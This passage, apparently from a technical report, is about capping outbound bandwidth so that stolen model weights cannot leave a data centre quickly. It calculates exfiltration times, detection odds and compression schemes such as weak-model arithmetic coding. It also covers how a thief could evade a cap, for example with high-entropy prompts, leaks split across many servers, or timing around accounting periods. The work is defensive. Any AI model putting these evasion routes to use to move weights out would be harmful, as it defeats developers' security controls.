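OpenAI (2025) put its API traffic at 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, dates the announcement to 6 October and gives the 2023 figure as 200 million a minute, so traffic grew thirtyfold in about two years. The 2025 figure excludes ChatGPT, which then had over 800 million weekly users.

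Google's numbers are more recent and larger. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 that the company's model APIs process 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than a few months earlier, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply* reported that Google as a whole processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2026.

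A defender has to guess what share of these token totals is output. In a reply to *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a reader suggested about 10%, based on figures from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. The post itself informally estimates that models take in twenty times as many tokens as they put out, which implies about 5%. The last column below uses both percentages and assumes 4 bytes per token.

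| Traffic | Date | Tokens per day, input and output | Output text per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 1.7 to 3.5 TB |
| Google's model APIs | Third quarter of 2026 | 46 trillion | 9 to 18 TB |
| All of Google | Mid-2026 | 107 trillion | 21 to 43 TB |

The last row is the least reliable. When the total was less than half as large, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued that such numbers mostly reflect computing effort. Reasoning models generate many tokens that the user never sees, and the total probably also includes the processing of images, audio and video. Much of the total may therefore never leave Google's servers as text.

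Rinberg and colleagues assume 1 TB of text a day, which matches the rough estimate for OpenAI in *Text compression can help secure model weights*. The post starts from OpenRouter's 1 trillion tokens a day and miscalculates their size at 2 bytes each as 500 GB instead of 2 TB. It then assumes that half of the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. Correcting the size raises the estimate to 4 TB, or 8 TB at 4 bytes a token. If 10% of the tokens are output, as a reader suggested, the 8 TB falls to 1.6 TB. The post's 1 TB estimate is still roughly right for 2025 because its errors happen to cancel out.

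One terabyte a day is probably too low for a large company's total output in 2026, but it is still reasonable for one model, which is what a cap has to protect. On the 10% assumption, a model that produced 29% of the output of OpenAI's API in October 2025 would have generated 250 billion tokens a day, the same as the hypothetical service. The 29% is only an illustration, because neither company says how its traffic divides among models or data centres. Dividing the traffic by data centre helps only if the thief can't break into several at once and take a different part of the weights from each.

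### Mistakes that change the answer

Counting prompts as output is the easiest mistake to make with published token totals. If every request to the hypothetical service were like the lawyer's, with 20,000 tokens in and 500 out, the total would be 10.25 trillion tokens a day. Someone who treated them all as output would calculate 41 TB of text and conclude that a cap was hopeless, but the outbound byte counter would show about 1 TB. When an estimate is far above the counter, the first thing to check is whether it includes prompts.

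Leaving out reasoning or non-text fields produces the opposite error. Suppose the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each summary, and the inference server sends them to the API server, which stores them without showing them to the customer. The text crossing the boundary is then 5 TB a day, although customers see only 1 TB. Dividing outbound bytes by visible output tokens reveals the problem by giving 20 bytes a token instead of 4. Images and log-probabilities also raise this ratio. Encryption and network protocols add some bytes too, so the developer should first measure the ratio on plain text requests. Reasoning that stays on the inference server does not count as egress, even if the customer is billed for it.

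A third mistake is to treat average entropy as a limit, and the byte counter can't reveal it. The thief's outside partner can choose prompts and settings that make the model's output unusually hard to predict. Asking for random digits allows up to 3.3 bits per digit, and a high temperature can raise the entropy of almost any response. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a motivated attacker may search for the best prompts, but they leave open how much the attacker would gain.

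Suppose ordinary requests average 0.5 bits per token and the partner's requests reach 10. With 1% of the service's tokens, the partner could receive 3.1 GB a day, twenty times the amount calculated from the ordinary average. Yet the average over all traffic would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.6 bits, which is easy to overlook. With 10% of the tokens, the partner could receive 31 GB a day. The developer can detect the problem by calculating entropy for each customer and looking at the highest values. For an upper limit, it should use the highest entropy that its permitted settings and prompts can produce, or 17.6 bits if it doesn't know that value.

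## Calculating how many days a theft would take

The *time to exfiltrate* is the least time a thief needs to get a useful copy of the weights out. It follows from the effective size and the output capacity:

time in days = effective size ÷ (daily output capacity × share the attacker controls)

The size and the capacity must use the same unit, either bits or bytes. The share is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that every outgoing bit carries weights to someone collecting them.

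### Bare links

The simplest case is a link with a fixed speed and no other restriction. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so a 100 Gbit/s link, which carries 10^11 bits a second, takes 80 seconds to send it. The table gives the same calculation for slower links and for the smallest of the three effective sizes, 62.5 GB.

| Link speed | 1 TB | 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 5 seconds |
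| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 5.8 days |

At the two higher speeds, the theft would probably be over before anyone read the first alarm. The cap of 100 GB a day in the first example is about 9.3 Mbit/s, close to the speed in the third row. At that rate, the theft would take ten days if the thief needs the whole file and only 15 hours if 62.5 GB is enough.

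### The hypothetical service

The imaginary service sends out 250 billion tokens a day. If each token carries 17.6 bits, the limit for a free choice among 200,000 tokens, a day's output can carry 4.4 × 10^12 bits. The full terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so stealing it would take 1.8 days. In the first three rows below, the attacker controls all of the output.

| Output capacity per token | Share controlled | 1 TB | 250 GB | 62.5 GB |
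|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6 bits | 100% | 1.8 days | 11 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 1 bit | 100% | 32 days | 8 days | 2 days |
| 0.1 bits | 100% | 320 days | 80 days | 20 days |
| 1 bit | 1% | 3,200 days | 800 days | 200 days |

Which row applies depends on what the developer enforces. If a device outside the attacker's control only counts tokens, the first row applies. If the developer compresses responses to an average of 1 bit per token and sets the cap to match, the link carries at most 250 billion bits a day whatever the attacker sends, so the second row is a firm limit. Getting down to 0.1 bits per token would take much stronger compression, or a check on the responses that leaves the attacker little choice in what to send.

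The calculated time ranges from under three hours to almost nine years for the same model and the same number of customers. A claim that a theft "would take 32 days" therefore means little without the effective size, the bits per token and the share used to calculate it.

### When the thief controls part of the traffic

The last row assumes that the thief's outside partner receives only one token in every hundred. The attacker can put stolen data into any response, but the partner receives only the responses to its own requests. A developer can rely on this only if equipment outside the attacker's control delivers each response to the account that asked for it. Otherwise, the attacker can address all outgoing data to the partner, and the share is 100%. Rinberg and colleagues similarly assume that no message may leave the data centre without a matching request.

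With the check in place, the partner must request the tokens and normally pay for them. One per cent of the hypothetical service's output is 2.5 billion tokens a day, or 5 million summaries. At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, this costs $62,500 a day, or $12.5 million over the 200 days needed to receive 62.5 GB. A state could afford that, but such a large customer would be hard to overlook unless it spread its requests over many accounts.

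Greenblatt argues in a post for Redwood Research that an attacker would struggle to sustain a huge volume of fake requests. The attacker might then have to alter responses to real customers, who would notice if the quality dropped. This is plausible, but it depends on how observant the customers are, and Greenblatt did not test it.

If the partner also chooses prompts that raise the capacity to 10 bits per token, 1% of the tokens will carry 62.5 GB in 20 days instead of 200 days. The 1-bit cap doesn't prevent this because it limits the average across the whole link, and other customers' responses may need less than 1 bit per token. To calculate a minimum time that holds against any attacker, the developer should use a share of 100%, and treat times calculated from lower shares as estimates of what is likely.

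### Choosing a cap from a target time

A developer usually decides first how many days a theft should take, then calculates the bandwidth cap by dividing the effective size of the weights by that time.

For the theft of 62.5 GB to take at least 180 days, the total rate cannot exceed about 32 kbit/s, which is 5 × 10^11 bits divided by 15.6 million seconds. This is slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. It allows 0.011 bits per token of the hypothetical service's output. The table gives the cap for other sizes and target times, with the allowance in bits per output token in brackets.

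| Effective size | 7 days | 30 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 13 Mbit/s (4.6) | 3.1 Mbit/s (1.1) | 510 kbit/s (0.18) |
| 250 GB | 3.3 Mbit/s (1.1) | 770 kbit/s (0.27) | 130 kbit/s (0.044) |
| 62.5 GB | 830 kbit/s (0.29) | 190 kbit/s (0.067) | 32 kbit/s (0.011) |

The same traffic needs 93 Mbit/s as plain text and 2.9 Mbit/s after compression to 1 bit per token. Even the compressed rate is ninety times the rate at which 62.5 GB would take 180 days to steal. A mass-market service can't close that gap by turning customers away, since it would have to refuse about 99 requests in 100. With a cap of 2.9 Mbit/s, a theft would take two days if the thief compresses the weights well and 32 days if the thief doesn't compress them at all. The cap rules out a theft in minutes, but for a longer delay the service also has to check its responses.

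The theft would take much longer if the model had little outside use. If the same 1 TB model served only 1,000 researchers, each receiving 100,000 tokens a day, their responses would come to 400 MB a day as plain text, which fits through a 37 kbit/s link. A thief who took over all of that traffic would need 156 days to move 62.5 GB, even if the developer had not compressed the responses. If the developer compressed them to 1 bit per token and lowered the bandwidth cap to match, the theft would take almost 14 years. A developer's newest model may have this little use for months before release, which is probably also when it is worth the most to a thief.

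The cap has to apply to the combined traffic of all the machines. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own limit of 10 Mbit/s, together they could send 100 Gbit/s, and the terabyte would be gone in 80 seconds instead of 9.3 days. Making the theft of 62.5 GB take 180 days would mean limiting each of the 10,000 servers to about 3 bits a second.

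The result also depends on the period over which the developer counts traffic. A monthly total of 10.4 GB allows the same average rate as a 32 kbit/s limit, and a thief needs six monthly allowances to collect 62.5 GB. But the thief could use the first allowance in the last minutes of one month and the sixth in the first minutes of another, with only four full months in between, which shortens the theft from 180 days to 120. A daily total of 347 MB shortens it by only about two days, and a limit on the rate itself doesn't shorten it at all. However, a rate limit has to allow for the busiest hour. If peak traffic is twice the average, the developer must either delay some responses or double the limit, which halves the guaranteed time. Combining a higher rate limit with a daily total avoids most of this problem.

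A security team can also choose a cap by deciding how much data it can accept losing before someone cuts the connection. If the team needs 24 hours to notice and stop a theft, a thief can take 31 GB at 2.9 Mbit/s, or half of a 62.5 GB model. At 32 kbit/s, the thief can take 347 MB, or about half a per cent of the model.

### Adding the chance of detection

A long theft gives the defender more chances to discover it. Brown and colleagues put this into a small model with two formulas:

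T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

chance of success = (1 − p)^T

T is the time in days, M is the size of the weights in bits, E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, and N is the number of users the thief controls. The fraction of those bits that can carry hidden data is s, and p is the chance that the defender detects the theft on any given day. The theft fails if the defender detects it before the copy is complete. Apart from p, the model has the same structure as the formula at the start of this section, since E × N × s is the capacity the thief controls per day.

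Brown and colleagues call c the compression ratio, which could lead a reader to enter 32 for 32-fold compression. The formula multiplies by c, so the correct value is 1/32. Entering 32 would make the calculated theft time 32 times longer than with no compression, when it should be 32 times shorter.

Their example is a theft of GPT-4, whose weights they assume total 2.88 × 10^13 bits. They suppose the service has 100 million daily users and the thief can control at most 0.2% of them, or 200,000 accounts, before the pattern becomes easy to detect. The usable fraction is a tenth and p is 0.1% a day. They then vary what an average user receives. The text-only user gets ten pages a day, and the other profiles add one image, half an hour of voice and half an hour of video. The table shows the results of the formulas for these inputs.

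| Usage profile | Bits per user per day | Time, no compression | Chance of success | Time at c = 1/32 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and images | 12.2 million | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 243 million | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | 99.98% |
| All of these and video | 9.2 billion | 3.7 hours | 99.98% | 7 minutes | over 99.99% |

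According to the paper's summary, compression shortens a theft from months to days, which matches the profile with images. For text alone, compression cuts the time from 16 years to six months, turning a hopeless plan into a likely success. With video, the theft is so quick that compression hardly affects the outcome. The voice and video rows apply only if the machines holding the language model's weights also send out the media, and Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the weights from the media output.

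Two of the inputs for text seem to overstate how much data the thief could extract. If a tenth of the data in each 4-byte token is usable, the thief can hide 3.2 bits per token, about three times the 1 bit of entropy assumed for ordinary responses. With 1 bit, the compressed theft would take 600 days and succeed 55% of the time. Ten pages a day is also a lot for an average user. Greenblatt quotes a figure from OpenAI's chief executive that the company generated about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. Spread over 100 million people, that is two pages each. But a thief's account that behaved like a busy company's could receive far more than ten pages.

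### What a constant detection rate leaves out

The weakest part of the model is p, the daily chance of detection. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for greater activity raising this chance. In the model, a thief who doubles the number of accounts halves the number of days and faces the same daily risk, so the best plan is always to take everything at once. A real security team would be more likely to notice a thief who did that.

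The opposite assumption is that the risk depends only on the amount of data moved. In the text profile, the thief moves 0.6 GB a day at a daily risk of 0.1%, and the compressed model is 112.5 GB. If each gigabyte carries that same risk at any speed, the chance of success is always 83%, and the profile with images no longer raises it to 99.6%. A lower cap then doesn't increase the chance of detection, though it still gives the defender more time to act on an alarm. The real risk probably depends on both time and volume, because a scheduled audit or a reinstalled server can expose an intruder who moves almost nothing, while a traffic alarm depends on volume.

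The formula also assumes that each day's chance of detection is independent of the days before. But if the monitoring system doesn't record the servers the thief is using, it will miss the theft every day. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitoring works and detects the thief with a probability of 0.2% a day, and a 50% chance that it can't detect this thief at all. The risk of detection on the first day is 0.1%, the same as in the paper. Over 6,000 days, however, the thief's chance of success is 50% instead of 0.2%. Over 188 days, the difference is small, 84% against 83%. Uncertainty about the monitoring therefore matters most for very long thefts, which are the least likely to succeed according to the formula.

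### How long intruders go unnoticed

Some evidence on p comes from *dwell time*, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, covers break-ins the firm investigated in 2025. Their median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired under false identities. Break-ins with BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies a hidden way back into a network, lasted 393 days on average.

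*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) distinguishes criminals who aim for quick damage from spies who aim to keep their access. A thief after frontier weights could be either, but the 122-day figure for espionage seems the safer comparison for a developer worried about state attackers.

If the daily chance of detection, p, were constant, it would be 0.57% for a median detection time of 122 days and 4.8% for a median of 14 days. Brown and colleagues use 0.1%, which corresponds to a median of 693 days and so is cautious by comparison. The table shows how often a theft of a given length would finish before it was discovered.

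| Basis for the detection rate | Chance per day | 2-day theft | 32-day theft | 180-day theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 0.1% | 99.8% | 97% | 84% |
| Espionage, median 122 days | 0.57% | 99% | 83% | 36% |
| All cases, median 14 days | 4.8% | 91% | 21% | 0.01% |

A two-day theft almost always succeeds, whichever rate is right. Even if the theft took 180 days, a spy would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding. Lowering that chance to 5% would require stretching the theft to around 530 days, which means a cap of 11 kbit/s for 62.5 GB.

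These percentages are rough, and Mandiant's data don't fit a constant detection rate. If every intruder faced the same daily risk of detection and the median were 14 days, fewer than one in 100 million would last 393 days, which was the average in the BRICKSTORM cases. Some intruders are evidently much harder to find than others, so a developer shouldn't expect to detect its most capable opponent in the median time.

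Mandiant can only count break-ins that someone discovered, so the longest dwell times may be missing from its figures. In 14% of the cases, the victims found out because the attackers told them, usually to demand money, and someone stealing weights would have no reason to do that. On the other hand, dwell time can overstate how long a thief has to exfiltrate the weights, because it starts with the break-in and the thief may not reach the weights until weeks later. A company that watches a few servers with one narrow job may also find an intruder sooner than a company with a large office network.

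Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond the usual 90 days, because investigators otherwise can't establish how a long intrusion began. Similarly, a developer that caps outbound bandwidth would need to keep its byte counts for longer than a theft would take. If it calculates that a theft would take at least 180 days but deletes its counts after 90, it could find an intruder and be unable to tell how much of the model the intruder had taken.

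### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts into three groups by speed. A fast theft ends before people can intervene. An intermediate one lasts days or weeks, so an incident-response team has time to detect and possibly stop it. A slow one lasts months or years, and the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

For the hypothetical service, a thief who needs 62.5 GB and can use all 17.6 bits per token finishes in under three hours, which is clearly fast. With compression to 1 bit per token, the theft takes 2 to 32 days, depending on the effective size, which puts it in the intermediate group. But two days is a short time for people to act, particularly over a holiday weekend, and the dwell times suggest most intruders go unnoticed for longer. The developer would need an automatic alarm on outgoing traffic to make use of those two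 days. At 0.1 bits per token, the theft takes 20 to 320 days, which could be either intermediate or slow.

If free models catch up within nine months, a thief who needs 320 days to copy the weights could download a comparable model by then. The stolen weights could still help the thief attack the live service.

### Can the cap outlast the model?

Greenblatt's lifetime limit on outbound data, set below the size of the weights, would stop a theft altogether instead of delaying it. It works when

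output tokens per parameter × bits per token < effective bits per parameter

Suppose the thief needs 1 bit per parameter. If the developer can compress responses to 0.1 bits per token, the model's lifetime limit is 10 generated tokens per parameter, compared with only one at 1 bit per token. The hypothetical model has 500 billion parameters and generates half a token per parameter every day, so it reaches the limit of 10 in 20 days.

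Greenblatt's upper estimate for lifetime output is 10 to 100 times the training data. Under the Chinchilla rule, that is 200 to 2,000 output tokens per parameter, far above 10. The limit therefore works only if the output stays below the amount of training data. Developers also depart from the Chinchilla rule when they want a model that is cheap to run. Qwen2-7B, one of the models in the compression experiments, was trained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter.

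His example of a short book for everyone on Earth assumed a future GPT-6 with 10^14 bytes of weights and 8 × 10^14 output tokens. He estimated the size by starting from about 10^12 bytes for GPT-4 after compression and assuming 100 times more computation per generation, split evenly between ten times more parameters and ten times more training data. He later checked the number of tokens against OpenAI's output of 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 produced a tenth of those words, it would generate about 2 × 10^12 tokens in six months, and tenfold growth per generation would bring GPT-6 to 2 × 10^14.

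Traffic has since grown very quickly. Business Today's *The AI War* (2026) reports that Google's models together process 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. At that rate, they process 8 × 10^14 tokens, the equivalent of Greenblatt's 8 billion books, in about a week. If 5 to 10% of the tokens are output, Google takes two and a half to five months to generate that much text.

Direct use by outside customers has also grown quickly, tripling in about nine months. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported more than 16 billion tokens a minute, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported nearly 32 billion by October. A cap that allowed 0.3 bits per token at the start of such a period would allow only 0.1 at the end, unless the developer raised it and accepted a shorter minimum time for a theft.

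For a single model, though, 8 × 10^14 tokens is still a high estimate, because the hypothetical service would need almost nine years to generate that many. The bigger problem with Greenblatt's example is its weight size of 10^14 bytes, which is 64 times the size of Kimi K3 and at least ten times the outside guesses for closed models.

The hypothetical service would output 9.1 × 10^13 tokens a year. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, that is 1.1 TB, slightly more than the weights as served and 18 times their smallest effective size. Even with this optimistic compression, the service's normal output would use up a lifetime limit smaller than the weights within a year. If the thief can compress the weights well, the limit would have to be lower, and normal output would use it up within weeks. A lifetime limit would easily work for the model with 1,000 users. Their output at 1 bit per token comes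 to 4.6 GB a year, so a 20 GB limit would last four years and still be less than a third of what the thief needs.

### Unit errors

Most wrong answers in these calculations come from mixing up bits and bytes, which changes the result by a factor of eight. In an online discussion of theft through model responses, a commenter divided 1 TB by 17.6 bits per token and got 57 billion tokens, which would cost $1.4 million at $25 per million. But 1 TB is 8 × 10^12 bits, not 10^12, so the thief would need about 454 billion tokens, at a cost of $11.4 million. For the hypothetical service, the same error would shorten the estimated theft time from 1.8 days to five and a half hours.

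The paper by Rinberg and colleagues has a similar notation error. It describes a 1 TB model with "1000Gb of traffic per day" and says the theft would take about one day without their defence. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits are only 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days at that rate. The one-day estimate is right if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes, which matches the terabyte of daily text the paper assumes elsewhere. Someone who took the unit literally would set the cap eight times too low or expect eight times too much delay.

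One line in Brown and colleagues misprints the size of half an hour of video as 9 × 10^12 bits, which is a thousand times too large. Their total uses the correct figure, 9 × 10^9. A reader who copied the misprint would conclude that a thief could take the compressed model in less than half a second.

It helps to convert everything to bits before dividing and to check the answer against a known value. A 1 Mbit/s link carries 10.8 GB a day, so a terabyte should take about three months to send.

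## Reducing the output that has to leave

The hypothetical service sends customers 93 Mbit/s of plain text, so its outbound cap must be at least that high unless the developer can deliver the same responses in fewer bits. Sending fewer bits is possible because a second model can predict much of what a language model writes.

### Compressing with a weaker model

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt proposes putting copies of the same weak model on both sides of the boundary. It should be a model whose theft would do little harm, such as an open model or one of the developer's older ones. For GPT-5, he suggested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. When the lawyer asks for a summary, the system works like this:

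1. The outer server gives the request a number, keeps a copy of the prompt, and sends the prompt, the number and the sampling seed inside.
2. The strong model writes the summary.
3. The inner copy of the weak model reads the prompt and goes through the summary, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each position.
4. *Arithmetic coding*, a standard compression method, uses these probabilities to turn the summary into a short string of bits. The inner server sends out the bits and the request number.
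5. The outer copy of the weak model computes the same probabilities, and the outer server uses them to recover the summary exactly.

A token to which the weak model gave probability p takes about −log2 p bits. Arithmetic coding achieves this by representing the whole text as an interval between 0 and 1. At each step, the encoder divides the current interval among all the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then keeps the part that belongs to the token the strong model wrote. Suppose the summary begins "The tenant must pay rent", and the weak model gives these five tokens the following probabilities:

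| Token | Probability from the weak model | Bits | Interval after this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 to 0.5 |
| tenant | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| must | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.13 to 0.33 |
| pay | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| rent | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.18 to 0.225 |

The last interval is 0.045 wide, which is the product of the five probabilities, and −log2 0.045 is 4.47 bits. The inner server can send the five bits 00110, because every binary fraction that starts with them lies inside the interval. The same words take up 192 bits as plain text.

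The outer server reads 00110 as 0.1875. This number falls in the part of the line for "The", so the first token is "The". The server adds it to the text, runs the weak model again, and finds that 0.1875 now falls in the part for "tenant". It continues until it has all five tokens. Rounding up to a whole number of bits happens only once per message, so it adds little to the length of a long response.

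A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes 10 bits, twice as many as the whole example. Greenblatt therefore suggests training the weak model to imitate the strong one, and training the strong model to write shorter responses that stay close to the weak model's predictions. Training the strong model this way could make its responses worse, so the developer would have to balance size against quality.

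Sharing the random seed with the outer server could shrink the message further. The server would then have the random numbers used to sample the strong model's output, so the message would only have to encode where the two models differ. Greenblatt was not certain which coding scheme would achieve this.

### Measurements of lossless compression

Compression is *lossless* if the customer receives exactly the text that the strong model wrote. Fabien Roger ran a small test of lossless compression for the Redwood Research post in 2024. He used Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, and Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers. He trained a larger Pythia model on Alpaca answers, had it answer other instructions at temperature 0, and trained a smaller Pythia model to imitate those answers. Compressing a separate set of the larger model's answers with the smaller model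 took less than 1 bit per token. Larger pairs of models did better, but according to the post, they were unlikely to get below 0.1 bits per token without further measures. The test was easier than compressing ordinary chat because there are no random choices to transmit at temperature 0.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested compression on conversations between real users and language models. Their weak model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sorted the conversations by topic and trained a small add-on to the model, called an *adapter*, for each of ten topics. The table gives the results for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations.

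| Weak model | Compression ratio | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B without an adapter | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| With an adapter for the wrong topic, on average | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| With an adapter chosen from the prompt | 0.097 | 1.45 |
| With an adapter chosen from the prompt and response | 0.092 | 1.37 |

These ratios compare the compressed size with about 15 bits per token, the number needed to identify each token in Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000. Plain text takes about 32 bits per token, so multiplying a service's outgoing bytes by 0.097 would overestimate the compressed size by more than a factor of two. It's safer to use the compressed bits per token directly.

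Both servers have the prompt, so they can each use it to choose the same adapter independently. The automatic method picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but mistakes did little harm because even the wrong adapters helped. A developer could also let the inner server choose after seeing the response. Telling the outer server which of ten adapters to use takes 4 bits, and for a 500-token summary the better choice would save about 38 bits.

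The results depend on the type of text. Roleplay needed 0.76 bits per token and creative writing 1.7. WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, averaged 1.55 bits when the adapter was chosen from the prompt. On Wikipedia articles, adapters reduced the size by only 16%, to about 2.2 bits. Rinberg and colleagues trained their adapters on text from the same collections as the test conversations, so a developer would have to keep retraining adapters as its customers' requests changed. The chat logs also come from older models, and a current model's responses could be easier or harder to predict.

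### Sending a shorter answer

Customers often don't need one particular wording, so a service can save more bandwidth with *lossy* compression, which doesn't reproduce the original text exactly.

Rinberg and colleagues tested two simple versions on 90 competition maths problems from AIME and 257 small Python tasks from MBPP. Claude Opus 4.5, a large model from Anthropic, wrote the solutions, and Mistral-7B compressed them. On the maths problems, a single full solution had a compression ratio of 0.073. Sending the most compressible of ten solutions reduced this to 0.063, a small improvement for ten times as much generation. Asking Opus to rewrite its solution as succinctly as possible reduced the ratio to 0.039, or about 0.58 bits per token of the original solution. Sending the most compressible of ten rewrites reduced it to 0.034.

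The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but their compressed size fell only by half. Rewriting removes phrases like "Therefore" and "Step 1", which the weak model predicts so well that they take almost no bits to encode, and leaves the equations and reasoning, which it predicts less well. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, rewriting shortened a typical solution from 2,100 characters to 590 but nearly doubled the bits per character.

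The most compressible full solutions were correct 72 to 74% of the time, and the rewrites about 70 to 71%. To check that a rewrite kept the reasoning and not just the final answer, the researchers hid the answer before Opus rewrote the solution, then had Opus work out the answer from the short version. They acknowledge that the short version might still give the answer away, for instance by mentioning that the answer has two digits.

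The study did not test whether people found the rewrites clear or useful. A student who wants an explanation is worse off if three quarters of it is missing. The lawyer's summary is already condensed, and cutting it to a quarter of its length could remove a clause the lawyer needs. A service could have the strong model send out a short plan for a weak model outside the bandwidth limit to expand into full prose, but the weak model might add mistakes.

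### Ten yes-or-no questions

The paper's most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the boundary attempts a problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The strong model answers them, and the small model revises its solution. Only the ten answers have to leave, so the whole response takes 10 bits. The questions don't need to be sent, because the inner server can run its own copy of the small model to reproduce them.

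Rinberg and colleagues used Haiku as the small model and Opus as the strong one. Opus's full responses averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens, depending on the test, so 10 bits is between 0.06 and 0.009 bits per token. They measured how many of Haiku's wrong answers became correct. For comparison, they also had Haiku answer its own questions, which requires no bits from Opus. The table covers the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not.

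| Test | Problems | Corrected when Haiku answers itself | Corrected when Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (Python) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
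| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The paper's abstract describes this as recovering 23 to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. The 72% comes from only 12 problems. Most of the improvement does not come from Opus, since over all eight tests Haiku corrected about 118 of the 557 problems with Opus's answers and about 107 without them. The ten bits from Opus therefore led to corrections on about 2% of the problems.

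One published transcript also casts doubt on how much the answers matter. Haiku asks whether a shopping bill totals $16, and Opus wrongly says no, but Haiku still reaches the right answer.

Better questions may help. When Opus wrote the questions as well as the answers, Haiku corrected 51.5% of the Python problems and 13.1% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. But a real system would then have to send out the questions too. Asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought small and inconsistent gains.

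The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether Opus could see the correct answers in the main experiment. In a variant where it definitely could not, and where a judge could end the questioning early, Haiku corrected 22.0% of its errors on average with Opus's help and 21.9% without it. This average includes problems Opus could not solve.

*Text compression can help secure model weights* calculates that the method could stretch a one-day theft to 250 days if it always worked, but says it is not ready for production. A service could try it first and fall back on lossless compression when the small model fails. At 1.45 bits per token, a 500-token summary takes 725 bits. If the questions worked for 21% of summaries, roughly the success rate on the problems in the table, the average would fall only to about 583 bits. At a 90% success rate, it would be 83 bits. The failures account for nearly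 all the traffic, so making the method more reliable would reduce traffic much more than asking fewer questions.

Reliability also matters to customers, who may not know that a small model wrote the response they received. On most of the standard tests, the process turned some of Haiku's correct answers into wrong ones, up to 11% in geometry. Nobody has tested it on summaries, advice or other tasks without a single correct answer.

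### Lowering the cap

Compressing responses slows a thief only if the developer also lowers the bandwidth cap to fit the compressed traffic. If the hypothetical service compresses its responses to 4.2 Mbit/s but leaves the cap at 93 Mbit/s, the thief can use the other 89 Mbit/s without delaying any responses. With the lower cap, a thief who controls the inner servers can still fill the whole link with weights, but the link carries much less. The thief would compress the weights anyway, so the developer's compression gives the thief no new advantage.

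The table applies two of the measured results to the service's 250 billion tokens a day.

| Form of the responses | Bits per token | Smallest daily total | Smallest average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 1 TB | 93 Mbit/s |
| Lossless, with an adapter chosen from the prompt | 1.45 | 45 GB | 4.2 Mbit/s |
| Short rewrites | 0.58 | 18 GB | 1.7 Mbit/s |

With lossless compression, the cap can be about 22 times lower than for plain text. It is still about 50% higher than the 2.9 Mbit/s that a round 1 bit per token would allow, so a thief who needs 62.5 GB would take 1.4 days instead of two. The figure for rewrites is less certain because it comes from maths solutions, which were easier to compress than chat even before Opus shortened them. Mistral's small vocabulary tends to split text into more tokens than a vocabulary of 200,000 would, so the service would probably need somewhat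 more bits for each of its own tokens.

### Keeping the two copies in agreement

Arithmetic coding works only if both copies of the weak model compute exactly the same probabilities. If the probabilities differ enough to change one decoded token, every later token may also be wrong, because each prediction depends on the text before it.

Such agreement isn't guaranteed, because GPUs round the results of their calculations, which makes the order of additions matter. In the 16-bit format common in language models, (2048 + 1) − 2048 gives 0, while 2048 + (1 − 2048) gives 1. The same model can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when it processes a different number of requests at once or runs on different hardware. Many earlier studies avoided the problem by compressing and decompressing on the same machine, but a service that compresses on one side of a boundary and decompresses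 on the other can't do that.

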